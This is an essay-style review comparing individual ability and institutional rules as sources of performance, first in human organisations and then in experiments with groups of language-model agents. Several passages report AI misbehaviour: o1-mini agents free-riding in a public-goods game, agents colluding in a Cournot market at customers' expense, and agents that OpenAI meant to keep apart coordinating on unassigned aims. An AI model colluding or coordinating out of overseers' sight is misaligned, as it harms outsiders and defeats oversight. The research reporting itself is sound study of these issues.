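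*The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (2004), by Boris Groysberg, Ashish Nanda and Nitin Nohria, reports a similar finding for stock analysts. It covers 1,052 star analysts at 78 American investment banks between 1988 and 1996, counting analysts as stars if they appeared in *Institutional Investor* magazine's annual rankings. In the year after changing firms, 46 percent did badly. Analysts' performance fell by about 20 percent on average after a move and had not fully recovered five years later.

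The analysts' rankings fell after they changed firms, although they were no less intelligent. Groysberg's later work found smaller losses among those who brought colleagues along or moved to a firm with better research support. Moving may not have caused all of the fall, because firms poach people after unusually good years, which tend to be partly luck and are unlikely to be repeated. Comparing them with stars who stayed put deals with part of this problem. The rankings also came from investors' votes, and an analyst who moves may lose votes for a while because clients have lost touch with her.

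In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues changed organisations' rules, which neither of the earlier studies did. Their experiment involved 17 large textile firms near Mumbai that owned 28 plants. Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at 20 of the plants. They then spent four more months helping managers adopt the remedies at 14 of those plants, which were chosen by selecting firms at random. The other six received only the diagnosis.

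The remedies came from a list of 38 standard practices. For example, staff were to record every defect, meet daily to discuss the causes, and keep count of the yarn in the storeroom. Productivity rose by 17 percent in the first year compared with the other plants. The owners had mostly not adopted these practices because they had never heard of them or did not believe they would pay.

Better routines for recording and discussing problems made a substantial difference with largely the same workers, machines and owners. But the sample was tiny, and skilled consultants also spent months helping the plants, so the experiment added expertise as well as rules. A follow-up about eight years later helps a little to separate the effects of the two. The consultants were long gone, and the plants had dropped about half the practices they had adopted, but they still used considerably more of these practices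 than the comparison plants did.

### Buyers and offices in Russia

Michael Best, Jonas Hjort and David Szakonyi made the most direct attempt to measure how much people and organisations each contribute to performance, in *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness* (2023). They used records of 16 million purchases by Russian public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, between 2011 and 2016. An official runs each purchase for one of these bodies, and the same official often buys for several. The researchers measured performance by the price paid for the same item.

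A small example shows why it matters that officials work for more than one body. Suppose Anna and Boris each buy the same case of paper for a hospital and for a school, and pay these prices:

| | Hospital | School |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anna | $90 | $100 |
| Boris | $100 | $110 |

Replacing Boris with Anna saves $10 at either place, and buying for the hospital instead of the school saves $10 with either buyer. If Anna had bought only for the hospital and Boris only for the school, the records would show a gap of $20 and no way to tell whether the buyer or the organisation caused it. The researchers fitted a statistical model of this kind, in which each purchase price is the sum of an effect for the product, one for the official, one for the organisation, and chance. (They worked with logarithms of prices, so the effects are percentages instead of dollars.)

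The researchers first had to work out which purchases were of the same product. Officials describe what they want in their own words, so the researchers trained a program to sort the descriptions into narrow product categories. They also repeated the analysis on medicines, which are easier to match exactly. To check the model, they looked at organisations that changed buyers. Prices fell when a more effective official took over and rose when a less effective one did.

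Officials and organisations together accounted for 39 percent of the variation in prices for the same item, and each contributed a substantial part. Buyers who paid less were not accepting poorer goods, since their purchases also scored better on measures of quality such as delays and contract disputes. An earlier version of the paper put the combined share at 60 percent, which indicates how much the estimate depends on the statistical method. When an official rarely moves between organisations, a few purchases that were cheap by chance can be mistaken for skill.

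The study also found that the value of a rule depends on who applies it. In some years and for some goods, Russia gave domestic manufacturers an advantage over foreign ones in bidding. This made purchases considerably cheaper under ineffective officials, although it would be expected to discourage competition and raise prices. Prices probably fell because more domestic firms bid in auctions that few had previously entered. Under effective officials, the rule brought no improvement. A town that copied a rule from a better-run neighbour might therefore get quite different results.

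This interaction makes it risky to treat the shares as fixed. The model also assumes that Anna is equally good everywhere, but the evidence on surgeons suggests that people are sometimes good mainly at the place they know. An official's effect also includes honesty and effort as well as intelligence, and an organisation's effect includes its location and the rest of its staff as well as its rules. For example, a remote hospital may pay more for paper because it has to be delivered over a longer distance.

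### Schooling and institutions across countries

Economists have had the same argument about whole countries, with one side stressing human capital (people's education and skills) and the other stressing institutions. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson supported the institutional side with an influential result in 2001. They argued that European colonists settled where they could survive and set up institutions that protected property, but set up institutions for extracting wealth where disease killed them. They reasoned that death rates among early settlers should affect income today only through those institutions, so they used differences in these rates to estimate the institutions' effect on income, which they found to be very large.

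Edward Glaeser, Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer replied in *Do Institutions Cause Growth?* (2004), objecting first to the measures of institutions. A common measure, investors' estimate of the risk that the government would seize their property, describes what a government does, whatever the rules are. Singapore under Lee Kuan Yew scored well because he chose not to seize property, though little would have stopped him. When they used measures closer to actual rules, such as how judges were appointed, they found little relation to growth.

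They also pointed out that settlers brought their education as well as their laws, so low death rates among them could have made countries rich through schooling. In their data, years of schooling in 1960 predicted growth over the next forty years better than constraints on rulers did. They think poor countries often grow under dictators who choose sensible policies, and that better institutions come later. South Korea, for example, was a dictatorship when its economy began to grow quickly.

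In reply, Acemoglu, Gallego and Robinson argued in *Institutions, Human Capital, and Development* (2014) that earlier estimates made schooling look far too powerful. Studies of individuals usually find that an extra year of school raises earnings by about 6 to 10 percent, while some comparisons of countries implied an effect four or five times as large. A country whose people had six more years of schooling than another's would be about 1.6 times as rich if each year added 8 percent, but about six times as rich if each year added 35 percent.

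To separate the effects of schooling and institutions, the study used a factor that had changed schooling without changing institutions: the number of Protestant missionaries in each former colony in the early twentieth century. Missionaries founded schools. For institutions, it used settlers' death rates and population density before colonisation. Across about sixty former colonies, the effect of institutions stayed large, and the effect of schooling shrank to roughly what studies of individuals would predict.

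This challenges Jones's argument in *Hive Mind*. Jones would attribute the larger effect between countries to the benefits that able people bring to others, but Acemoglu and his colleagues attribute most of it to institutions that are correlated with schooling.

Neither side has a test that fully separates the effect of institutions from that of education. Missionaries also printed newspapers and lobbied colonial governments, so they may have influenced institutions directly. David Albouy found in 2012 that the original study used death rates from other countries for 36 of its 64 countries, often on doubtful grounds, though Acemoglu and his colleagues maintain that the result holds after corrections. Education and institutions also affect each other. Educated people may demand better courts, and governments that face elections may build more schools, so one country's history can support either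 account.

The division of Korea in 1945 is the closest we have to an experiment that changes a country's institutions but keeps its people the same. The North started with more of the heavy industry, but the South became many times richer. Glaeser and his colleagues argue that formal limits on rulers cannot explain the gap, because both halves were dictatorships for decades. This is a fair point about those limits, but the South also let firms own property and trade at market prices, which is a large institutional difference too. A ruler also had to choose each set of rules, and we can't tell from a single pair of countries how much that choice depended on who the ruler was.

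### How much each factor explains

These numbers cannot be combined into a single split between the contributions of intelligence and institutions, because a factor can explain differences in performance only where the factor itself varies. If every council hires equally good engineers, the engineers' ability will explain none of the gap between councils, even though the water mains would fail without them. In Almaatouq's experiment, skill varied widely and the rules did not vary, so skill was the dominant factor. In the hidden-profile experiments, the members were alike, but the way information was distributed among them varied and determined most of the result.

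With that caution, members' general intelligence seems to explain from almost none to about 8 percent of the differences between small groups on a new task, and much more when the task resembles an IQ test or when researchers correct for unreliable scores. Skill at the particular task matters more. Changing the organisation around the same people also has sizeable effects, such as the 17 percent gain in the Indian plants and the 20 percent loss among analysts who moved. In the Russian data, the only data here in which both factors vary freely across the same purchases, people and organisations each explain a substantial share of the variation, but together they leave most of it unexplained. On this evidence, it is hard to argue that either factor is negligible. For countries, the statistical evidence is currently stronger for institutions, but the best instruments behind it are too weak to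 support a numerical estimate.

Nearly all of this evidence measures success at aims that somebody had already chosen. Price records show how cheaply a hospital bought paper, but not whether it should have spent the money on nurses. National income is also a chosen aim, and many voters would trade it for shorter working hours or cleaner rivers. Even for moral judgement, the researchers in Woolley's experiments gave scores, which means they had decided beforehand what counted as a good answer.

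A 1992 experiment by Stasser and Dennis Stewart comes a little closer. They gave groups a murder mystery with a hidden profile. They told some groups that the clues were enough to identify the culprit, and others that the clues might not be enough and that they should judge who was most likely to be guilty. All the groups had the same clues, but those told that the clues were enough brought out more of the crucial ones and named the right suspect much more often. People deciding whose street gets new pipes first may well see it as a matter of judgement. If they behave like the second set of groups, they will share less of what they know in a case where nobody can check the result.

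## Evidence from groups of AI agents

Researchers can rarely change a human group's members and its rules separately, which is why the Russian officials who made purchases for several offices were so useful to study. With AI agents, an experimenter can easily run one model under two sets of rules, or two models under the same rules, then wipe the agents' memory and repeat the trial with the same evidence. Any difference in the results then comes from what the experimenter changed or from chance.

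### How to test a rule

In a preprint of August 2026, Han tries to compare the two kinds of change directly. Han's four kinds of rule apply in turn: ρ sets who reports what, V sets which reports count as evidence, U sets how the shared record changes, and Φ sets how the deciding agent sees that record. If r stands for the latest reports and p for the record so far, the new record is U(p, V(r)), and the deciding agent sees Φ(U(p, V(r))).

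These rules change what information a model receives, whereas a stronger model can do more with the same information. Asking a model the same question ten times, or presenting the same facts more neatly, therefore doesn't count as an institution.

A team may do better under a new rule for an incidental reason, such as the extra steps it adds. Han therefore also tests a broken version of the rule, which keeps the steps but removes the information the rule relies on. For example, one rule sends each kind of evidence to the agent with the right credentials, and in the broken version the credentials mean nothing. Suppose the working rule raises accuracy from 40 to 90 percent and the broken one raises it from 40 to 55. Han would credit the rule with only 35 of the 50 points, because the broken version also gained the other 15.

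Finally, Han compares a small model that has the rules with a large model that doesn't, using the same number of model calls for each.

### A small model with rules against a large one without

The main comparison uses two models from Meta, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, which have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Han ran 50 trials of each task.

One task is a puzzle with twelve possible answers, labelled A to L, and sixteen cards. Each card gives one clue, such as that the answer is neither K nor E, and no agent holds enough cards to solve the puzzle alone. Under the institution, each agent copies its clues into a standard form, the system checks the form against the card, and the accepted clues go into a public table. A final agent reads the table and answers. How well this worked depended on how many of the important clues reached the table:

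| Cards dealt | Decisive clues in the table | Trials in which the table settled the answer | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three agents, two cards each | 36% | 0% | 26% |
| Three agents, four cards each | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| Four agents, four cards each | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the last arrangement, each card went to exactly one agent. The small model had rules for pooling the cards and was right every time. The large model had the same cards but no such rules, and it was right about 42 percent of the time, a difference of 58 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 44 to 72).

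A defender of the intelligence view can fairly object that the large model did badly because it had to work from partial views, when the experimenter could have put all sixteen cards in a single prompt. Han accepts that the result should reverse if a capable model can pool the information itself. The comparison therefore applies only where nobody can give one model all the information, as in a town where the clues are spread among residents and repair crews.

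In a second task, several reports repeat the same tempting but wrong clue. This is correlated error, in which members make the same mistake because they share a source, so their agreement adds little evidence. Voting, debating and asking again don't help, because every agent is reasoning from the same bad reports. The institution instead checks each claim against the original record before accepting it. With this rule, the small model's accuracy was 0.68 higher than the large model's without it (0.55 to 0.81).

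Han also examined which part of checking matters. In 30 pairs of trials, Han changed one report so that it misstated a clue in the correct format, and kept everything else the agents had said the same. A rule that checked only the format accepted the false report, while a rule that compared the report with the card rejected it and raised accuracy by 50 points.

With the false report removed, accuracy was still about 7 points lower than in trials that had never contained one. The final agent saw exactly the same text in both cases, so this difference was due to chance, which gives an idea of how imprecise the preprint's smaller results are. The gains of 0.58 and 0.68 are far too large to be noise, but they come from one preprint, on artificial puzzles, using 2024 models that newer ones have surpassed.

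### Agents that don't share what they know

Han's agents had to file their clues. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested agents that could talk freely. The researchers assembled 65 decision problems modelled on the hidden-profile experiments with people.

In one of these, four agents choose between three places to shelter. They all know that West City has well-supplied hotels across a bridge, that East Town has volunteers at the end of a tunnel, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't: the river is just below the bridge, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and a massive fire is blocking the truck. Each of these facts isn't much of a warning by itself, but together they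 rule out the bridge and the tunnel, so the right choice is North Hill, which has a driveway as well as the trails.

The researchers gave three such problems to groups of people and to groups of GPT-4.1 agents:

| Correct answers | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts from the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 13% | 39% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1% | 23% | 73% |

GPT-4.1 did better than people when it had all the facts and worse when it had to get them from other agents. This comparison covered only three problems, too few to establish a general difference between people and models. But all 15 models tested on the full set of problems did worse when the facts were scattered. On average, groups were right 30.1 percent of the time when the facts were scattered, while a single agent with all the facts was right 80.7 percent of the time.

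The agents could use the facts once they had them. On a sample of 18 problems, forcing every agent to share all its facts in the first round raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 4 to 93 percent. Adding a secretary to summarise the discussion raised it only to 24 percent, because the secretary could summarise only facts that the agents had already mentioned.

Li and colleagues also tried a short procedure that didn't tell the agents they knew different things. For two rounds, each agent had to share one or two relevant facts and give one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Then each summed up the evidence and voted. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 4 to 80 percent, and that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 17 to 73 percent. Each model was the same before and after, so this is strong evidence against the claim that members' ability alone determines a group's performance.

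The size of the gain is less certain. Gemini 2.5 Flash had scored 55 percent on the full set of problems without any procedure, so either these 18 must have been unusually hard for it or the conditions must have differed. The procedure would probably raise scores less on the other problems.

Discussion raised accuracy by 35 points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven, although the larger groups had different problems to solve. *Consilience* (2026), which discusses the same benchmark, warns that adding agents or rounds of discussion doesn't guarantee better reasoning.

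### Agents with interests of their own

In those experiments, every agent wanted the group to find the right answer. Han also simulated groups in which some members gain by misreporting. When an auditor checked 10 percent of reports, the group's accuracy rose from 0.27 to 0.54. This worked better than giving the reporters more accurate information without auditing them. But when the auditor couldn't tell false reports from true ones, sanctions didn't help at any of the four levels of severity. This is almost true by definition, because a penalty that is never imposed can't change behaviour. Still, it is a common mistake to set penalties before working out how to detect violations.

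But the reporters in this simulation were simple programs. When Han gave language models from the Llama and Mistral families the same opportunity to misreport, they reported truthfully in all 2,400 decisions. The simulation therefore shows how an audit would affect agents that respond to incentives, but it does not establish that these language models do.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found language models that acted selfishly. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public-goods game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put in a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally. If all seven gave everything, each got back 32 tokens. But with all seven in one group, each token given returned only about 0.23 tokens to the giver, so each agent was better off keeping its own tokens and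 sharing in everyone else's.

Before contributing, each agent also chose between two groups. In one, members could spend a token to take three from another member or give one to another member. The other group had no sanctions.

| Model | Average contribution | Choices of the group with sanctions | Contributions of 5 tokens or fewer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
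| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% |

The last two are reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. The researchers conclude that better reasoning can undermine cooperation. o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff, which fits this conclusion. But o3-mini at medium effort never free-rode, and the models differ in much more than reasoning ability. The instructions also gave the agents no goal, so o1-mini may have treated the game as a textbook exercise in game theory. The researchers ran the experiments in early 2025 and could afford to run two of the models only once each.

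In every round, o1-mini's agents could join a group with sanctions, which would have helped them, but they mostly declined. In human versions of the game, people move to that group over time. Sanctions do not always help the agents who join, either. Each agent also received 20 tokens a round for sanctions, so even a group that neither contributed nor punished would have earned 40 each. In its single run, o3-mini at high effort averaged 37, presumably because its agents spent so much on fining one another.

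Sometimes the members of a group cooperate in ways that harm people outside it. In a Cournot market, firms decide how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose two firms have no costs and the price in dollars is 120 minus their combined output. If they compete, each makes 40 units and earns $1,600 at a price of $40. If they agree to make 30 each, the price rises to $60 and each earns $1,800, at the customers' expense.

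Language models that play this game can drift into such agreements. In *Institutional AI* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues compared a written ban on collusion in the agents' instructions with public rules and stated penalties, which a separate program applied whenever it found evidence of collusion. The ban made no reliable difference, while the enforced rules cut severe collusion from 50 percent of runs to about 6 percent. This fits Han's simulation of audits, though here the agents that responded to the penalties were language models. Han also cites Maxim Chupilkin's *Artificial Institutions* (2026) among recent studies in which changing the rules substantially changed how groups of language models behaved.

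Agents may also develop practices that no designer chose. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) reports that in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating and had meant to keep apart began to coordinate and pursued aims that nobody had assigned them. A designer who studies only a group's official rules will miss these practices.

### What organisation costs

Organising a group takes effort that its members could have spent on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured this by comparing single agents with four kinds of team. In one kind, the agents worked separately and their answers were then combined. In the others, they reported to a coordinator, debated as equals, or did both. The study covered 260 combinations of model, team and task, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and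 Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each team was allowed the same total amount of text as the single agent it was compared with.

A coordinated team raised accuracy on financial analysis from 35 to 63 percent, a relative gain of about 81 percent. One agent could read the news, another could read company filings and a third could consider the effect on operations, all without waiting for one another. Every kind of team did worse than the single agent on planning tasks in Minecraft, with accuracy between 17 and 35 percent compared with the single agent's 57 percent. To build a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe and placed the blocks. A team would assign one agent to look up the recipe and another to check supplies that everyone could already see, leaving only the third to build. Averaged over all six kinds of task, teams made almost no difference (−0.3 percent).

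The study reports that teams of separate agents amplified errors by a factor of 17, compared with about 4 for teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate how much extra computing the errors caused. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to predict performance. Using only the AI model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents, it explained 36.0 percent of the variation in results not used to fit it. Adding sixteen terms, mostly about coordination, raised this to 37.3 percent. Organisation can matter a great deal within each task and still add little to a general formula, if it helps with finance and hurts with planning, so the small increase doesn't establish the intelligence view. Within a given kind of task, the statistical model picked the best form of team 87 percent of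 the time.

The fixed budget strongly affects these results. It averaged 4,800 tokens, or pieces of words, so each agent in a team of four had about 1,200, including those used to communicate with the others. This is very little for current agents. With more computing, dividing the work would reduce performance less.

The political economist Andrew Hall describes a different problem with overhead in *Building Political Superintelligence*. He left agents to govern themselves, and their constitution grew to nearly 10,000 words. Li and colleagues' discussion rule took two rounds and a vote, and it set the point at which agents had to stop exchanging facts and decide. Hall's agents seem to have had no such stopping point. His account is short and doesn't identify the models or give the number of agents, so it is an anecdote about what can go wrong.

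It is also one of the few experiments that even approach the question of purposes. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that existing experiments have studied only partial societies. A planner, a programmer and a reviewer that build software together have different jobs but no competing objectives. The same is true of the agents in Han's puzzles and Li's shelters, and those tasks also have a correct answer that the experimenters know. The agents in the public-goods game and the Cournot market did have competing interests, but the experimenters set the payoffs. None of these groups had to work out what its goals should be.

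### Which rules better models make redundant

Han ran three further tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 to see whether a better model could do by itself what the rules did. In one, the models had to keep a record current as later observations replaced earlier ones. In another, they had to decide from public credentials whose evidence to use, and in the third they had to deal with reports from sources that might have a reason to mislead. They had to do all this from the raw material.

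Claude gained nothing from the rules in any of the three tests, while Gemini gained some benefit and DeepSeek gained a lot. This is strong, direct evidence that a model's own ability can substitute for rules, because Claude already did unaided what the rules would have helped a weaker model do.

But each result rests on only ten pairs of trials. If a rule rescued one case in ten, ten trials would miss the effect about a third of the time. The tasks also differed from those on which the 8B model had beaten the 70B. In those, the large model lacked clues or had to rely on contaminated reports, whereas here the raw material contained what the model needed. The results therefore don't show that Claude could have solved the card puzzle with a quarter of the cards.

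The weakest models also did not always gain the most. When Han gave the record-keeping test to three other models, the rule added 15 points each for the models with 9 billion and 24 billion parameters, and 30 points for the one with 235 billion. Only the 30-point gain was clearly above zero. A model may need some ability before it can use a well-kept record, so a rule could become more useful as models improve and only later become unnecessary.

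Software can also replace a rule without any improvement in the model that makes the decision. On questions that require facts from several passages, Han tested a hand-written rule that linked passages through the names they mention. The rule found 13.5 percentage points more of the needed passages than a standard keyword search, but a search tool trained on examples beat the rule by 7 points. The final agent also answered better when it received the same passages in plain order rather than as a network of links.

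Some of the benefit of debate may already exist inside single models. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, describe an experiment that two of them ran with colleagues on DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The step-by-step text these models write before answering often reads like an argument between people with different points of view, who question and correct one another. Rewarding a model for correct answers was enough to produce this pattern, without training it to write this way. When the researchers strengthened the conversational pattern, accuracy on hard problems improved.

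Evans and colleagues call this internal debate a society of thought and take it as evidence that good reasoning is always social. It supports the opposing view at least as well, because if one model can conduct the debate by itself, a designer may not need several agents. But the voices in such a debate all come from one model and one prompt. The debate can catch errors in logic, but no voice has information that the others lack, and they may all share the same false belief.

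Getting other agents to reveal what they know seems to be a separate skill, and the models that Li and colleagues tested varied widely in it. When facts were scattered among the agents, groups of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents were right 67 percent of the time, the best result of any model. They noticed when another agent mentioned something new to them, and asked for more. Versions of GPT-5 solved the problems well alone but did little better in groups than the smaller and older GPT-4.1 mini. Later models may also learn to ask, as Gemini did, which would make the rule about sharing facts less important. But developers who test their models one at a time wouldn't notice this change.

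A rule that improves a group's accuracy with one model can reduce it with another. When Li and colleagues told one of four GPT-4.1 agents to disagree with the rest, accuracy on three problems rose from 23 to 49 percent. The same instruction lowered accuracy with Gemini 2.5 Flash from 89 to 31 percent, probably because its agents were already exchanging facts well and the dissenter interfered. Even rules that worked before therefore need retesting when a team changes models.

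Rules against misreporting will probably last longer, because better reasoning helps agents write convincing false reports as much as it helps other agents spot them. An agent that reads a report still needs evidence to check it against, and may need someone else's permission to see that evidence.

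## Whether very capable AI could do without institutions

In Han's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did unaided what weaker models needed rules to do. If AI systems keep improving, they might make many more rules redundant, including those that companies and governments run on. The claim is that capability can substitute for institutions, which is compatible with institutions having been essential until now.

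### One system in place of a bureaucracy

Many institutions exist because people are slow, forgetful and at odds with one another. The town's water department has supervisors because nobody can read every report, files because staff forget things and leave, and committees because its offices want different things. If copies of one very capable system did all this work, the copy that took a call about brown water could record the details, and the copy scheduling repairs would read them in full. Neither would withhold bad news to protect its career, because they would share the same aims.

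Instructions would also arrive intact. If each layer of management passes on 90 percent of what matters in an order, only 59 percent remains after five layers.

In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) apply this reasoning to government. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at least as good as people at every kind of decision. The US government's inventory of its own AI uses, begun in 2023, had over 1,000 entries, but most of these systems only processed data or advised an official. The researchers argue that with AGI, governments would by default give most tasks to an "artificial bureaucrat". To do a policy analyst's job, one AI agent might read the licensing rules, another might check case law, and a third might ask outsiders for data. A human administrator would then approve or reject the result.

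Some faults of present institutions come from a lack of intelligence. The American tax authority audits an unusually large share of people who claim a tax credit for low-paid workers, partly because its automated system can handle only simple returns. These audits particularly affect Black single mothers. Bullock and colleagues expect a more capable system to handle the complicated returns of the rich, and to be less likely to start an audit over a minor discrepancy.

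They also consider replacing the layers of a bureaucracy with a "single, vast, AGI system" behind one interface, which would send information wherever a task needed it. They worry that a state with such a system might watch and control everyone, or might lose its authority to private groups with AGI of their own. They also doubt that AI agents would reliably have the loyalties that human officials bring to their work.

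Much of the argument for automation follows from defining AGI as at least as good as people at every decision. By that definition, AGI can do each task in an office at least as well as people can, but it doesn't follow that an office is only a collection of tasks.

Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, went further shortly before he joined the White House in 2025. He wrote that a chief executive's commands lose fidelity at each level of an organization, and that soon millions of AI agents would respond to "jump" by asking "how high?" He noted that Republicans were at the same time advancing the theory of a "unitary executive", in which the president holds all executive power. In 2026 *New York Magazine* reported him as saying that AI might replace the Supreme Court and then the US government, resulting in "AI as governments". Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi,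 who quote Ball at length in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, say his politics are more complex than his 2025 remarks might suggest.

The most general version of the claim comes from an online comment on AI researcher Stephen Casper's *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, which argues that AI safety will always depend on a struggle to build and maintain good institutions. The commenter replied that if people can control or align systems vastly more competent than themselves, most of today's institutional problems can "clearly be overcome by being smarter and more competent". On this view, the struggle lasts a few decades at most. The commenter accepts that challenges one might call institutional would remain, but expects humanity's successors to handle them.

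### What the single system leaves out

In this picture, a bureaucracy is mainly a device for carrying out orders. Farrell and Shalizi follow the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1965 that explicit central coordination may be only a small part of how organisations coordinate, and that the rest is mutual adjustment. For example, the foreman of a water crew hears that the gas company will dig up the same street in May, and moves his job to match. Nobody above him ordered this or needs to know about it. Officials also revise their goals as they work, as officials at the Work Projects Administration did, so there is often no finished order to carry out.

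AI agents could take over much of this. If one agent schedules the water crews and another the gas crews, the agents can adjust to each other, probably faster than two foremen would. Lindblom's argument counts against relying on a single chain of command, but it doesn't show that people must do the adjusting. Agents that keep adjusting to one another under fixed roles would also be an institution, staffed by AI instead of people.

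Farrell and Shalizi also worry about unusual cases. Developers train statistical models to do well on average, which makes the models worse at handling cases that are rare in their data. When an official meets a case that a policy's writers didn't foresee, she may rethink what the policy means, but an algorithm applies the rule it has already learned, sometimes with misplaced confidence. Similarly, a summary of 10,000 letters to the council may report that most of them are about bills and leave out the one from a retired plumber who remembers a lead main that isn't on any map.

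Farrell and Shalizi think this problem affects every statistical model, including those not yet invented. It seems less serious for a system that can read each letter separately and look for odd ones. But if the system missed the plumber's letter, the town would probably find out only if he could complain and get somebody else to look at it.

Other obstacles have little to do with processing information. Fukuyama describes an engineer from a leading AI firm who suggested that AGI would soon be able to provide clean drinking water to struggling cities in poor countries. Fukuyama answered that people already know what a good water system looks like. Residents don't want higher bills, unionised workers don't want to lose their jobs to automation, businesses don't want the streets torn up, and the finance minister has other priorities. Many poor countries also have armed "water mafias" that buy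 water where it is cheap and resell it at extortionate prices. He argues that a superintelligent machine might understand these obstacles but would have no way to overcome them.

That seems too strong, because good negotiators sometimes overcome opposition. Suppose a new water system is worth $50 million more to residents than it costs to build, but plant workers will lose $10 million in wages. If residents pay the workers $15 million over ten years, both groups gain. A very capable adviser might find such a deal where tired councillors had missed it. But the workers would give up their jobs now in return for payments from councils that nobody has elected yet, so they would want a contract and a court that could enforce it. Confronting the water mafia would also require police officers it hasn't bribed.

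Evans and colleagues doubt that we should expect a single superior mind. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of living and thinking together, such as language, writing and law, and that AI will continue this pattern. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their role in the economy, so Evans and colleagues consider the accounting system functionally more intelligent than the scribe.

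Evans and colleagues therefore recommend "institutional alignment", which means building digital equivalents of courtrooms, markets and bureaucracies. They compare developers' main way of shaping AI models today, having people rate the models' answers, to a parent correcting a child, and they doubt that it can work for billions of agents. They point out that a courtroom works because it has defined roles for a judge, attorneys and a jury, whoever fills them.

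The history is suggestive but fairly weak evidence about AI. The scribe needed an accounting system partly because his memory was limited and he would eventually die, and a machine might have neither limit. The argument about courtrooms is better because it depends less on anyone's limits, as it is a bad arrangement for even a brilliant judge to also be the prosecutor.

### When judgement becomes cheap

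Very capable AI could make some institutions more necessary. Lovén's *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) argues that AI now produces competent-looking judgement, such as peer reviews, legal briefs and rankings of job applicants, at almost no cost. Economists, by contrast, often say that AI lowers the cost of prediction while human judgement stays scarce. Courts, journals and licensing bodies exist to produce trusted judgement, so they now compete with AI. Lovén's *AI-augmented science and the new institutional scarcities* (2026) more harshly calls AI's competent-looking judgement a "counterfeit of judgment".

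People use polished work as evidence of competence, but it is weaker evidence when AI helps incompetent people produce it. Suppose half the engineers who send reports to a council are competent. Without AI, 90 percent of the competent engineers and 10 percent of the incompetent ones write a convincing report. A convincing report then has a 90 percent chance of coming from a competent engineer. If AI lets 80 percent of the incompetent engineers write one, that chance falls to 53 percent, and the council has to check claims that it used to accept.

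Lovén lists four things that become scarce. The first is verified signal, meaning claims that somebody has tested. The second is legitimacy, which an institution uses up when it issues AI-written decisions that no human verified. The third is knowledge of where a judgement came from, including which model produced it and who edited it. The fourth is integration capacity, meaning how much AI judgement a community will accept before it stops trusting the institution. Lovén suggests measuring this capacity by how many people dissent, or choose a human-only service when they can.

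These scarcities may be partly temporary. If an AI's judgements are better than people's, it is wrong to call them "counterfeit", and better AI could also make judgements easier to check. Trust might grow as people see the results. Lovén argues that better tools cannot increase integration capacity, but has not ruled out that a long record of good decisions would. But such a record would persuade people only if they trusted whoever kept it.

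*The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) warns that verification may shut out legitimate participants if it is too burdensome and invites manipulation if it is too lax. If the town accepted photographs of brown water only from phones that digitally sign each image, it would get fewer fakes but hear less from residents with old phones.

### Better information, but whose rules?

In *Building Political Superintelligence*, Andrew Hall takes a middle view. He expects AI to make citizens and governments much better informed, and to give each citizen a tireless delegate that could watch council meetings, claim benefits and comment on new regulations. He thinks researchers can fix AI's current shortcomings. For example, his team found that AI models recommended Japan's Communist Party to left-wing voters, apparently because the models could read the party's website but very little from established newspapers.

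Hall worries most about who would write the rules. A citizen's AI delegate would run on infrastructure owned by an AI company. If she asked it to file a complaint against that company, it might do what the company wanted. Hall thinks the principles that companies have published for their models are only memos by well-meaning leaders, because each company writes, interprets and enforces its own principles and can change them at any time.

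Hall, who discloses consulting income from Meta and others, suggests a constitutional convention for AI. He also suggests that a company could promise to give outside reviewers the power to halt its work, provided its competitors did the same, as in arms control. He concedes that companies have weak reasons to give up power and that neither governments nor customers currently press them hard enough. A more capable model would not change those incentives and might make the power more valuable to keep.

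### Functions that capability could absorb

The dispute is easier to judge by taking the functions of institutions one at a time. A very capable system could probably take over much of the work of routing, summarising and remembering information, though part of each function would be harder to replace.

Routing means getting information to the right person in a form she can use. The branches of the American armed services use such different vocabularies that the Department of Defense has a programme to standardise their terms. Farrell and Shalizi think language models are extremely well suited to translating between these vocabularies. But they add that some differences in wording reflect real differences in how the branches operate, and a smooth translation could hide those differences until it was too late.

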